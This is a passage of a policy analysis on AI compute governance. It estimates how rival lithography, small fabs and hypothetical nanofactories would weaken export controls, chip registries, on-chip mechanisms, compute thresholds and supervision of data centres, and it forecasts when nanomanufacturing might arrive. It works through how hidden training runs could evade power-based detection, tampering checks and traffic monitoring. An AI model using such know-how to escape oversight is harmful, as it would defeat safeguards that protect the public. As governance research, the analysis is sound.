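| Total | $0.6 million to $1.5 million | |

The allowances for equipment and design are rough guesses based on today's data centres and chips. Even so, a million H100s with five years of electricity would cost about $33 billion, which is 20,000 to 60,000 times the total. If the machine performed at the bottom of its range, equivalent to 1,000 H100s, it would still be 20 to 60 times cheaper than the chips it replaced.

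The computer accounts for almost none of the total cost. Nanofactories could also make some of the surrounding equipment, but $1,000 per kilogram is a high price for a transformer or a pump, so most buyers would get these from ordinary suppliers. The cost of nanofactory production would have to fall much further to lower the price of power equipment.

Free hardware alone would reduce the cost of computing much less. If H100s were free, five years of computing on one would cost $3,000 in electricity, one eleventh of the current total of $33,000. Further savings would have to come from cheaper energy or more operations per joule. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that their efficiency limit also caps how much computing a fixed budget can buy, however cheap chips become.

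Licences could change the price more than any item in the table. Nvidia sells the B200 for about five times what it costs to make, and a company that controlled the only nanofactory could charge billions of dollars for a machine that cost it $1,000 to make. But the design would be a file and the nanofactory could copy itself, so once several owners had both, competition would push the price towards the cost of materials and power.

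### Energy as the remaining limit

A million of these machines would weigh about a thousand tonnes, and a million nanofactories could make them in a few hours or days. Running them would take 100 gigawatts, about 3 per cent of the world's average electricity output. One gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, would run 10,000 machines. At Drexler's figure, those 10,000 machines would equal 10 billion H100s, about 200 times the estimated present world stock. At the central estimate of the limit for today's chip technology, they would equal 300 million H100s, about six times the stock.

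A new power supply would take up far more room than the computer. Solar panels yield about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and weather, so one 100-kilowatt machine would need 2,500 square metres of them, roughly a third of a football pitch. If nanofactories made panels weighing a kilogram per square metre at $1,000 per kilogram, the panels would cost $2.5 million, several times the price of everything else. They would also need land and energy storage for the night, and faster manufacturing would not shorten planning disputes.

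Davidson and colleagues estimate that energy on Earth would allow AI computing to grow by about five orders of magnitude, on top of any gains in efficiency. They put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and suppose that it could rise a hundredfold. They also suppose that solar power could increase the economy's total energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's output from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

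The hundredfold rise is easier to imagine than the rest, and part of it may have happened already. A world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would draw 20 to 35 gigawatts, or 0.6 to 1 per cent of the world's electricity. The 3,000-fold rise is close to a physical maximum. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, so this rise would require about 60,000 terawatts, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. To supply that much, solar panels that turned a third of sunlight into electricity would have to cover all the land and oceans.

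Without that, computing power could still grow very substantially. If AI's share of electricity could rise only thirtyfold, Drexler's efficiency would multiply the world's computing power by about 200,000, and ideal silicon chips would multiply it by about 6,000. Reversible machines that ran more slowly could exceed both figures, but they would need more material for the same work (mostly carbon, which is cheap) and more nanofactory time to assemble it.

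## Which controls would fail, and which would hold

A hardware-based control fails when people can get enough computing power without governments noticing or being able to stop them. New manufacturing could cause this by making computing cheaper, by reducing the electricity it uses, or by adding chipmakers that no cooperating government can influence. Rival lithography and small fabs are real projects that would mainly add chipmakers. Nanofactories would have all three effects, if anyone can build them.

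### One training run on different chips

The EU's threshold applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The energy that a run of this size needs is

energy = number of operations / operations per joule

At full utilisation, H100s would use about 7 × 10^12 joules, or 2 gigawatt-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes 10 megawatts as the size above which satellites reliably find a data centre. The table shows the power the run would draw if it lasted 30 days, and the largest 30-day run that would stay under 10 megawatts.

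| Chips | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Average power over 30 days | Largest 30-day run on 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 gigawatt-hours | 2.8 megawatts | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| H100 at a tenth of the price | 2 gigawatt-hours | 2.8 megawatts | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Central limit for today's chip technology | 10 megawatt-hours | 13 kilowatts | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Drexler's computer | 280 kilowatt-hours | 390 watts | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |

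Real clusters draw more power, because chips typically reach about 40 per cent of their rated speed in training, so the run needs more of them, and the servers around them also use power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. With both factors included, the run would need nearly 10,000 H100s and about 13 megawatts for a month, just above the satellite limit.

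Cheaper chips alone would not change this power signature. With the chips' price spread over a five-year life, the run costs about $1.9 million in chips and $200,000 in electricity. If H100s cost a tenth as much, the total would fall from $2.1 million to about $400,000, but the run would still use 2 gigawatt-hours, and the site would still need the same power lines and cooling.

More efficient chips would remove the run's power signature. With chips 200 times as efficient as the H100, the run would draw about as much power as ten American homes, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a 100-kilowatt load has no distinguishing power signature. At Drexler's figure of 10^16 operations per joule, a one-kilowatt machine would finish the run in 12 days and use about $28 of electricity. A kilowatt's worth of H100s would need more than 200 years.

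This conclusion would hold even if Drexler's figure were far off. At the bottom of the planning range suggested earlier, where 100 kilowatts powers 10,000 H100-equivalents, the run would still draw only 39 kilowatts for a month.

Ordinary chips are moving in the same direction, though slowly. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, which would produce a 200-fold gain in 11 years. Some of that improvement probably comes from using fewer bits per number. At 16 bits, the B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which came out roughly two years earlier. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take more than 20 years.

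A training run on chips from small fabs would be easier to find because it would use more energy. Coarse circuits have longer wires and run at higher voltages. If a chip had features 20 times as large as the H100's, close to the best that Zeloof achieved in his garage, and ran at 3 volts instead of 0.75, each operation would take roughly 320 times as much energy (20 × 4²). The run would draw nearly 900 megawatts for a month, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

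### Export controls

An export ban works only while the excluded buyer has no other source of comparable chips. Of the rival lithography projects, only a working Chinese EUV machine would create such a source, for China and any country it chose to supply.

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own industry, while lax ones can be circumvented. The model fits the dispute over the Match Act, but it cannot show how strict the controls should be, because that depends on how quickly Chinese toolmakers can improve.

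Officials would probably see this loss coming. A laboratory can cut open a processor, measure its features and work out what kind of machine printed it. Officials could also watch the price of smuggled chips, which sell at a premium when a ban is working. If the premium disappeared while demand stayed high, buyers would probably have found another source.

Small fabs do not threaten the ban while their chips remain so coarse. The resolution of any small lithography tool on sale, and the area it can print in an hour, would show whether that is changing. A wafer holds about 60 H100-sized chips, and each chip might have 60 layers. A tool that printed one wafer layer an hour at 15 nm could therefore average one chip an hour, or nearly 9,000 a year before losses. That is about the number of H100s in the example run, so such a tool would need its own export controls.

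If nanofactories worked, a ban on chips would achieve little, because anyone with a nanofactory, a design file and a supply of simple chemicals could make them. Governments could ban exports of nanofactories, but each one could make more, so the ban would have to stop the first machine from reaching a country. A drop in chip sales would be a late sign that the controls had failed, because buyers would stop importing chips only after they had started making their own.

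### Registries

A chip registry depends on a complete list of producers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Rival lithography would not change the list much, since it would add only a few large sites.

A government could refuse to report its chip output, but inspectors could still estimate it from purchases of materials and parts, such as high-bandwidth memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal an undeclared site. If China developed its own complete supply chain, most of these records would be in Chinese hands. Foreign officials would then notice a growing gap between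 the chips in use and the parts they could account for.

Records of AI chips are already incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, and a government with legal powers could do much better.

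Hundreds of small fabs would be a nuisance for a registrar but not a serious problem. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, according to Sastry and colleagues. A registry of AI chips therefore leaves out almost all chips, and could leave out the sensors and simple controllers that small fabs make. Registrars would have to add any small fab whose tools exceeded the limits on resolution and speed described above.

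An unrecorded fab adds chips at a roughly constant rate, but an unrecorded nanofactory could also build more nanofactories. With a doubling time of three days and enough power and feedstock, one machine could become about a thousand in a month. At Drexler's figure of 1.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making a one-kilogram computer would use as much electricity as a fan heater uses in half an hour, so inspectors could not detect production by its power use. They would most likely learn that their records were incomplete when they found an unregistered computer.

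Koopmanschap and Barten expect that fabs will always be easier to find than the illegal data centres they might supply, so inspectors will start missing data centres before they miss fabs. This reasoning does not apply to nanofactories, which could be as small as the computers they made. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if governments control new production, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. If nanofactories existed, governments would have to keep searching indefinitely.

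### On-chip mechanisms

Chips have on-chip mechanisms only if their manufacturers build them in. A new American chipmaker would have to follow American rules, and Chinese fabs would follow Beijing's, so rival lithography might add one government to the small group that has to agree to require the mechanisms. Officials could check compliance by buying chips on the open market and testing them. Small fabs would not affect the mechanisms for now, because their chips cannot train a frontier model and so don't need a licence check.

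A nanofactory would build whatever its design file specified. A government could require the mechanism in every approved design, but the rule would bind only people who used approved designs. Inspectors would discover the failure when they found working computers without the mechanism, and by then the owners might have many more of them.

More powerful computers would also make tampering more worthwhile. Ansari accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could open a chip and alter its circuits, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. If so, a mechanism would only need to make tampering expensive and leave evidence of it. That argument assumes an attacker needs thousands of chips, but if one machine drawing about a kilowatt matched 10,000 H100s, altering a single machine might be enough.

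The production testing that Aarne and Petrie propose has the same weakness. Testing one device in a thousand would probably expose a large compromised batch, but would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a single altered device. Inspectors would have to test every device without destroying it.

Aarne and Petrie accept that some malicious actors would get small amounts of unregistered compute, but think this would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models. That is reasonable at present, because a few H100s would take many decades to complete the example run, but it would not be if a few kilowatts were enough to complete it in days.

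The mechanisms would still be useful to people who wanted to prove what their own computers had been doing. Aarne and Petrie point out that secret chip manufacture matters only if the goal is to enforce rules on everyone. Even if others owned nanofactories, two governments could use a trusted mechanism to show each other what a particular declared computer had been doing. But neither could prove this way that it had no undeclared computers.

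### Compute thresholds

The EU's law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a training run, regardless of who made the chips, so new manufacturing would not affect the definition. Developers could still count their operations, and regulators could still fine a company that openly sold a model in Europe without meeting its duties. However, the number of people able to cross the threshold could change a great deal.

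Rival lithography would affect that number only slightly, because it would barely change the price of a finished chip. Chips from small fabs would make the run more expensive. But if nanofactory computers cut the cost of computing by a factor of 20,000 to 60,000, as estimated earlier, the run would cost between $35 and $105 instead of $2.1 million. If the computers performed a thousand times worse than Drexler's figure, the run would cost $35,000 to $105,000, which many individuals could still afford. These sums leave out staff, data and failed attempts.

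Legislators could raise the threshold. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows this but sets no formula for doing it automatically, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. That tenfold increase would do little against a 20,000-fold fall in cost. An increase large enough to keep the number of regulated developers small would exempt every model the threshold covers today.

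Regulators could track how many developers report crossing the threshold. That number would rise sharply if training became cheap and everyone complied. Capable models from people who had declared no training run would be more worrying.

### Supervised data centres

Supervision depends on finding any significant cluster outside the declared sites. Of the five controls, it would be the least affected by rival lithography or small fabs. Chips printed by a rival machine would need about as much power and cooling as ASML-printed chips of the same design, and chips from small fabs would need far more. A Chinese supply chain would leave large data centres just as visible, but it would make supervision harder to negotiate, because no foreign government could cut off the supply of chips if China refused.

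Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem is solvable at any threshold if the chips are already inside a supervised site. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could order the power cut to the whole building. This would work equally well on a computer from a nanofactory, as long as the computer was in the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for computers elsewhere to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for an international agency to visit. A 13-kilowatt computer could be in almost any commercial building. Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records, public reports and inspections of suspect sites. A nanofactory computer might leave few such records, since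 its owner could make it on site and cool it with ordinary equipment. Whistleblowers and spies could still reveal it, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

Detecting prohibited runs by their power use is the only control whose failure regulators could predict with simple arithmetic. They would compare the power a prohibited run needs with the smallest load inspectors can identify, and update the comparison whenever a more efficient chip came out. A 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP would draw 100 kilowatts on chips about 28 times as efficient as the H100. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of improvement, ordinary chips would reach that efficiency about seven years after the H100. A ban that applied only to larger runs would remain verifiable for longer.

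The table summarises how each control would fare.

| Control | What it relies on | Rival lithography | Small fabs | Nanofactories, if feasible | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No other source of comparable chips | Hold, but fail against China if its EUV machines work | Hold while the chips are coarse | Fail | Smuggled chips lose their price premium |
| Registry | A complete list of producers | Holds, with a gap for any state that refuses to report | Holds for AI chips | Fails | More chips in use than known parts can explain |
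| On-chip mechanisms | Cooperative manufacturers and few chips without the mechanism | Hold if the new makers' governments require them | Hold | Fail as a requirement, but work as voluntary proof | Tests find powerful chips without the mechanism |
| Compute thresholds | Expensive training and honest or visible developers | Hold | Hold | Bind only developers who comply | Capable models appear with no declared training run |
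| Supervised data centres | Hidden sites large enough to find | Hold | Hold | Hold inside declared sites, fail outside them | A prohibited run needs less power than inspectors can detect |

### Governing only the frontier

A serious argument against this pessimism is that nanofactories would make computing cheap for everyone, including the companies that already lead, so the most powerful models might still come from a few very large and visible projects. Regulators could concentrate on those and ignore the rest.

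Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide the clearest way to think about this. They start from the falling cost of reaching a given result. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware and better software both contribute to such falls. Manufacturing acts on the hardware part:

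training compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar

An increase in FLOP per dollar has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model, so the richest developers can reach capabilities they couldn't afford before.

At today's costs, $2.1 million buys the 10^25 FLOP run and $1 billion buys about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If computing became 20,000 times cheaper, the smaller run would cost about $100, and $1 billion would buy about 10^32 FLOP. A developer spending $1 billion would still have the same advantage over one spending $2.1 million. At Drexler's efficiency, a run of 10^32 FLOP would draw nearly 4 gigawatts for a month, which no government could overlook. The performance effect would therefore keep the frontier visible even if its hardware became thousands of times more efficient, as long as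 the leading developers used the savings to train larger models.

Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that the compute needed for any particular capability falls over time, while the compute needed for a frontier model rises. In their view, how far this weakens governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. If the worst risks come from whichever models are most capable at the time, overseeing a few large developers addresses them. Those developers would also discover dangerous capabilities first, so they could warn others and use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers with weaker models did.

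The reply fails when a fixed level of capability is dangerous no matter who has it. Pilz and colleagues give the example that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. A model that nobody can control is another example. The leading companies might recognise the danger and decline to build it, but falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build it. Pilz and colleagues therefore claim only that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

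The length of that time depends partly on manufacturing. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years. At that rate, a 20,000-fold fall in the cost of computing would take about 29 years, which is long enough to strengthen public health systems or replace insecure software. Nanofactories could produce the same fall in the time they took to spread from their first owner to many others, which might be months if each could build another within days.

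Leaders can also lose their advantage without any change in hardware. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more computing could add almost nothing after that. When performance reaches a ceiling like this, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up.

An agreement to halt AI development, like the one Barnett describes, would create such a ceiling deliberately. The leaders who complied would stop advancing, while cheaper hardware would put the prohibited runs within reach of more and more people outside the agreement. Pilz and colleagues see the same problem with a long voluntary pause. Governing the moving frontier may therefore be enough for licensing and safety testing, but it cannot sustain a ban meant to keep a certain capability from existing anywhere.

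Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance might remain important even if hardware improved dramatically, because AI would still need computing power. They were considering quantum, optical and brain-inspired chips, and doubted that any would soon replace ordinary silicon for training. The argument is weaker for nanofactories, because governments can control an input only if they can control its supply. Sastry and colleagues also recommend using the compute that governments can control to prepare defences against the compute that they cannot. This would be good advice even if nanofactories proved impossible, since ordinary progress also lets more people train dangerous models.

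### How long the concentration might last

Two assessments from 2026 deal directly with the chip industry's concentration. They differ in emphasis more than in substance.

In August, Barnett argued that chipmaking without large fabs is unlikely soon, because earlier semiconductor processes matured slowly. The long history of X-ray lithography supports this view. The argument is even stronger for nanofactories, whose builders would have to develop most of the underlying chemistry as well as the machines. This reasoning depends on research continuing at roughly its historical pace.

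Barnett also thinks it is much easier to track new chips and keep production concentrated than to find chips already sold. This is surely correct as long as chips are made in fabs, because a handful of factories make the new chips, while the old ones are spread among thousands of owners. Barnett therefore advises governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept future verification.

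Nanofactories would reverse that comparison. At Drexler's figure, fifty 100-kilowatt machines would match the estimated world stock of AI chips, so the chips already sold would hardly matter. Any building with a nanofactory could produce new ones. At the cautious end of the planning range, matching the stock would take 5,000 machines, which is still a small number for devices that might cost about a million dollars each, including their power supply.

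Ansari warned in April of a nearer danger, that the concentration of manufacturing on which hardware-level governance depends may not last. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chips, and Ansari reports conflicting judgements of its progress. One source describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in areas such as EUV, while another says some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because China can make some good chips with older machines at high cost.

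Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies started now, the mechanisms would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. China aims to produce working chips through its EUV programme between 2028 and 2030. Working chips are a long way from mass production, so the mechanisms might still arrive in time, but several more years of delay could make them too late.

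The two assessments are compatible, because a world without large fabs can be decades away while a second supply chain is only one decade away. Export controls could therefore lose most of their effect on China long before any other control failed. Governments could also recover more easily from a second supply chain than from the spread of nanofactories. Barnett rates the loss of the ability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A second supply chain would be difficult to reverse in the same way, because its fabs would stay where they were and its government could later agree to inspections. Nanofactories that had spread to many owners would be closer to the released model, since destroying them would not help if even one remained and could make more.

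## What would come first: new manufacturing, better software or advanced AI

Cheap, untraceable computing power would do the most harm if it arrived while governments were still trying to prevent anyone from training a dangerous AI system. If such a system already existed, or if better software had already made it cheap to train, new factories would change much less. The order of events matters mainly for nanofactories, since rival lithography would not make training much cheaper.

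### Three possible orders

If nanofactories came before advanced AI, they would probably make it arrive sooner, because developers could attempt training runs that nobody can afford today. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that atomically precise manufacturing could make arrays of billions of tiny processors, each running at one gigahertz on less than a microwatt. He estimated that it could cut the power needed for a given computation about a millionfold compared with computers at the time.

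Software progress also makes a given capability cheaper to reach, so one way to estimate how much sooner developers could reach it is to convert the saving on computing into years of software progress. Estimates of that progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which would make the 20,000-fold fall in the cost of computing estimated earlier worth between 2.4 and 9 years. The conversion is rough because computing power cannot replace good training data. But developers would get the whole gain at the same time as the controls on chips were failing.

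If advanced AI came first and then developed nanofactories, the controls on its training would already have succeeded or failed. As Barnett explains, failure would be hard to undo because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and no developer can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to control inference, down to clusters of a few chips, and nanofactories would make that even harder. If one copy of a model needs eight H100s, a one-kilowatt machine that matched 10,000 H100s could run 1,250 copies. If the controls had succeeded, the people supervising the AI would probably also hold the first nanofactory designs, and could decide whether to share them.

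A third possibility is that governments agree to hold AI back for decades. Under the regime that Barnett describes, they would prohibit large training runs and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Research in chemistry and microscopy could continue, and might eventually lead to manufacturing methods that make hidden training cheap. Dangerous AI would still be possible, and the agreement would depend on controls that these methods could defeat.

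### When nanofactories might arrive

Forecasts of APM have a poor record. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* says Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would arrive within 30 years. It also abandons its author's earlier view that the technology would probably exist by now if there had been credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was researching it.

By January 2015 Drexler was more cautious, telling Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although a well-organised and focused effort might manage it. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (June 2015) reported that Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and Adam Marblestone of MIT thought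 it was further away. Neither the investment nor the agreement followed, so the shorter forecast has not been tested.

Moriarty gave the most specific reasons for doubt in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014). He said that microscopes might, optimistically, build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but with no way of scaling up the process. He thought advanced APM was extremely unlikely before then, meaning before the mid-2040s. CBN's experiments may be slightly ahead of that schedule, but their largest reported structure has 18 added atoms, while a diamond particle only 2 nm wide has about 700.

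Ben Snodin, who defined the three grades of APM, published a more explicit estimate in 2022. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent, a guess that he called unstable, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. By advanced nanotechnology he meant anything roughly as capable as consequential APM. Only 1 to 2 percentage points came from cases in which it arrives before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The rest came from multiplying three guesses:

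16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (it follows by 2040) ≈ 3%

The first of these numbers is probably the most out of date. Someone who now put transformative AI by 2040 at 60 per cent would get 12 per cent from the same formula. Earlier AI would also leave more time before 2040, which would raise the 40 per cent. Most of Snodin's total therefore comes from a forecast about AI. His estimate for manufacturing arriving first would shrink if AI now seems closer, because manufacturing would have less time to get there before AI.

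Snodin thought it 20 to 70 per cent likely that the technology was feasible and, if it was, gave 2110 as his median date for its arrival. One critic replied that the chance of it arriving by 2040 without transformative AI was below one in 10,000. The work would need several breakthroughs in sequence, and simulations are too resource-intensive and inaccurate for researchers to pursue many of them in parallel.

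Some newer forecasts are much higher, but they concern easier achievements and come from very few people. In December 2024, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* gave a 24 per cent chance by 2030, 56 per cent by 2040 and 77 per cent by 2050. Proof of feasibility could come decades before a working nanofactory. In November 2025, about 16 traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* put the chance at 14 per cent. That question concerns core APM, the lowest of Snodin's grades.

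Even core APM would need much better chemistry than anyone has demonstrated. Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* has too few traders for its price to be informative, but it sets a clear test, requiring at least 99.99 per cent of the intended bonds to form without introducing defects. The best step in Cowie and colleagues' experiments failed in 2 of 73 attempts, so its failure rate would have to fall about 270-fold to meet that test.

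### How much AI could speed up the research

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this claim and separates it into two parts. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, but almost nobody has studied whether enough capable workers could then build a nanofactory within a couple of years. In April 2025, about ten traders on Manifold's *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* gave a 51 per cent chance to a wait of six months to a year and a 30 per cent chance to more than two years.

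Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI will have a large effect. He expects design to be the bottleneck in the later stages, as it was for proteins, and AI to set the pace. But he told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that soft molecular machines are difficult to design and relatively simple to make, while hard ones are simple to design but nobody can make them yet. If so, design software will help most at the start of his path, with soft machines, and less towards the end, with hard ones, where fabrication is the obstacle.

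AI could also prepare for a nanofactory before one existed. Drexler's list of useful preparations includes a catalogue of parts, a design language, quantum-chemical models of the reactions and finished designs for products such as computers. An AI system could do all of this without a laboratory. This work could greatly shorten the time between the first nanofactory and the first AI processor it makes, though it might not bring the nanofactory itself much closer.

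Industry would probably change in stages too. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Workers might become twice as productive, better management might triple firms' productivity, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. Fully automated robot factories would come next, and nanotechnology last. AI would take over mental work before physical work because there is more data on how people do mental work, and because software avoids the delays of handling real objects. In this sequence, nanofactories would arrive after advanced AI, when robots could already build and run more laboratories.

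The main reason to expect a long wait is the need for experiments. The obstacles Moriarty lists in GiveWell's notes include making larger objects, working faster, correcting errors, seeing what is being built and mastering the chemistry of surfaces. Researchers also have to know and control which atoms are at the end of the microscope's tip. AI could suggest solutions to all of these, but someone would still have to test them, and CBN's results have already contradicted one calculation about which bond would break. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he expected many stages of development, with a few years between meaningful advances; ten advances three years apart, for example, would take 30 years.

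Other obstacles have less to do with speed. Shvydun and colleagues describe a field scattered across many specialities, which AI might help to unify by combining their results. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* argues that the engineering problems may be insurmountable in practice, in which case no amount of intelligence would produce a nanofactory.

A simple formula shows why the two sides reach such different answers:

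time with AI = time without AI × (design share / design speed-up + experiment share / experiment speed-up)

Suppose the research would take people 40 years, with half the time spent on design and half on experiments. If AI made only the design work 100 times faster, the project would still take about 20 years. If it also made the experiments five times faster, the project would take about four. Once design is fast enough, better access to laboratories would shorten the project more than better ideas would.

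Testing reliability could be especially slow. Building an assembly arm would require a tool that fails no more than once in 3 million transfers. To be 95 per cent confident of that, researchers would need to see about 9 million transfers in a row without a failure. If each took an hour, 1,000 microscopes working day and night would need about a year to test one kind of transfer. A nanoscale arm performing a million operations per second could do it in nine seconds. Experiments would therefore be slowest before the first fast machines existed, and AI could do little to speed them up except obtain more microscopes or find a faster test.

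To narrow such disagreements, Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology or what resources it would use. They might assume a specific number of AI workers, each running on one H100 and able to replace a remote employee, and specify the workers' speed and access to physical equipment. For APM, the target could be a one-kilogram nanofactory that makes working processors and can copy itself in three days. The number of microscopes available would probably affect the answer as much as the number of AI workers.

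The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's study of solar power, which found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double a minimal system in weeks. Epoch AI considers analogies with fast-breeding animals weak evidence on their own. It accepts that nobody can model a superintelligent system in detail, but argues that researchers can still find useful bounds. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems probably could not, people who expect rapid progress would have to say which further abilities would make it possible.

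Such engineering studies have sometimes been right, but a sound calculation can come decades before the machine it describes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples from the successes.

### Software is likely to erode the controls first

Software is already making compute thresholds less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. The time needed for any particular saving is

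years = log(total saving) / log(yearly saving)

The table compares these rates with ordinary chips, whose performance per dollar doubles about every two years.

| Saving | Software, 3-fold a year | Software, 60-fold a year | Ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold (from Grok 4's training run to the EU threshold) | 3.6 years | 1 year | 11 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 1.7 years | 20 years |
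| 20,000-fold (low estimate for nanofactories) | 9 years | 2.4 years | 29 years |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at the faster rate a developer could already match it with a training run below the EU's threshold. But the faster rate cannot last long. After ten years at that rate, matching Grok 4 would take less than a billion operations, which a phone can do in under a second. Ten years at the slower rate would cut the computation needed about 59,000-fold, a large but more plausible reduction.

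Unlike cheaper hardware, better software can also move a dangerous model below the threshold, where the law no longer covers it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to supervise more developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says governments may likewise have to monitor more of the world's chips as dangerous activities need less compute. Barnett thinks this kind of governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

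Distributed training is a more direct way around supervision. Chips in a normal training run exchange results constantly over very fast links, which is why developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site work longer between updates, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. Leading AI companies and smaller groups are publishing research on this, and Barnett cites work on a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.

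Suppose inspectors ignored clusters of up to 16 H100s. One cluster of that size, running for a year at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Fifty could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, if coordinating them wasted no computation. After two years of software progress at the slower rate, six clusters could achieve the same result.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller clusters. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although Barnett warns that competent adversaries might disguise them. These measures would be more likely to work while untracked chips were scarce. Distributed training hides chips without reducing the number needed, so it would become more dangerous if new factories supplied untracked chips.

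Software can also improve a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem. Barnett suggests that running a model long enough to make it dangerous may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. With nanofactories, people could build clusters of that size without inspectors knowing.

If AI research continues freely, better software will probably make today's compute thresholds ineffective before nanofactories do. Even at the slower rate, software progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability a thousandfold by about 2033, while Snodin put the chance of nanotechnology arriving by 2040 at only a few per cent. A second chip supply chain in China could arrive sooner, but it would hardly affect thresholds. Better software would also be harder to undo than new factories. Barnett rates software progress as almost impossible to reverse.

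### If governments restricted AI research

Barnett argues that any attempt to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

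Successful restrictions could slow software progress enough that ordinary chip improvements became the faster cause of erosion. At a 3-fold yearly saving, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 7.6 months. At 60-fold, it halves every two months. Ordinary chips take two years to deliver an equivalent gain, so restrictions would have to slow software progress to about a third of its pace on the lower estimate, or a twelfth on the higher one.

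Governments could manage improvements from known fabs under such an agreement, because they would send all new chips to supervised sites. Production they could not monitor would be a greater danger. Nanofactories therefore matter most if an agreement works and lasts for a long time.

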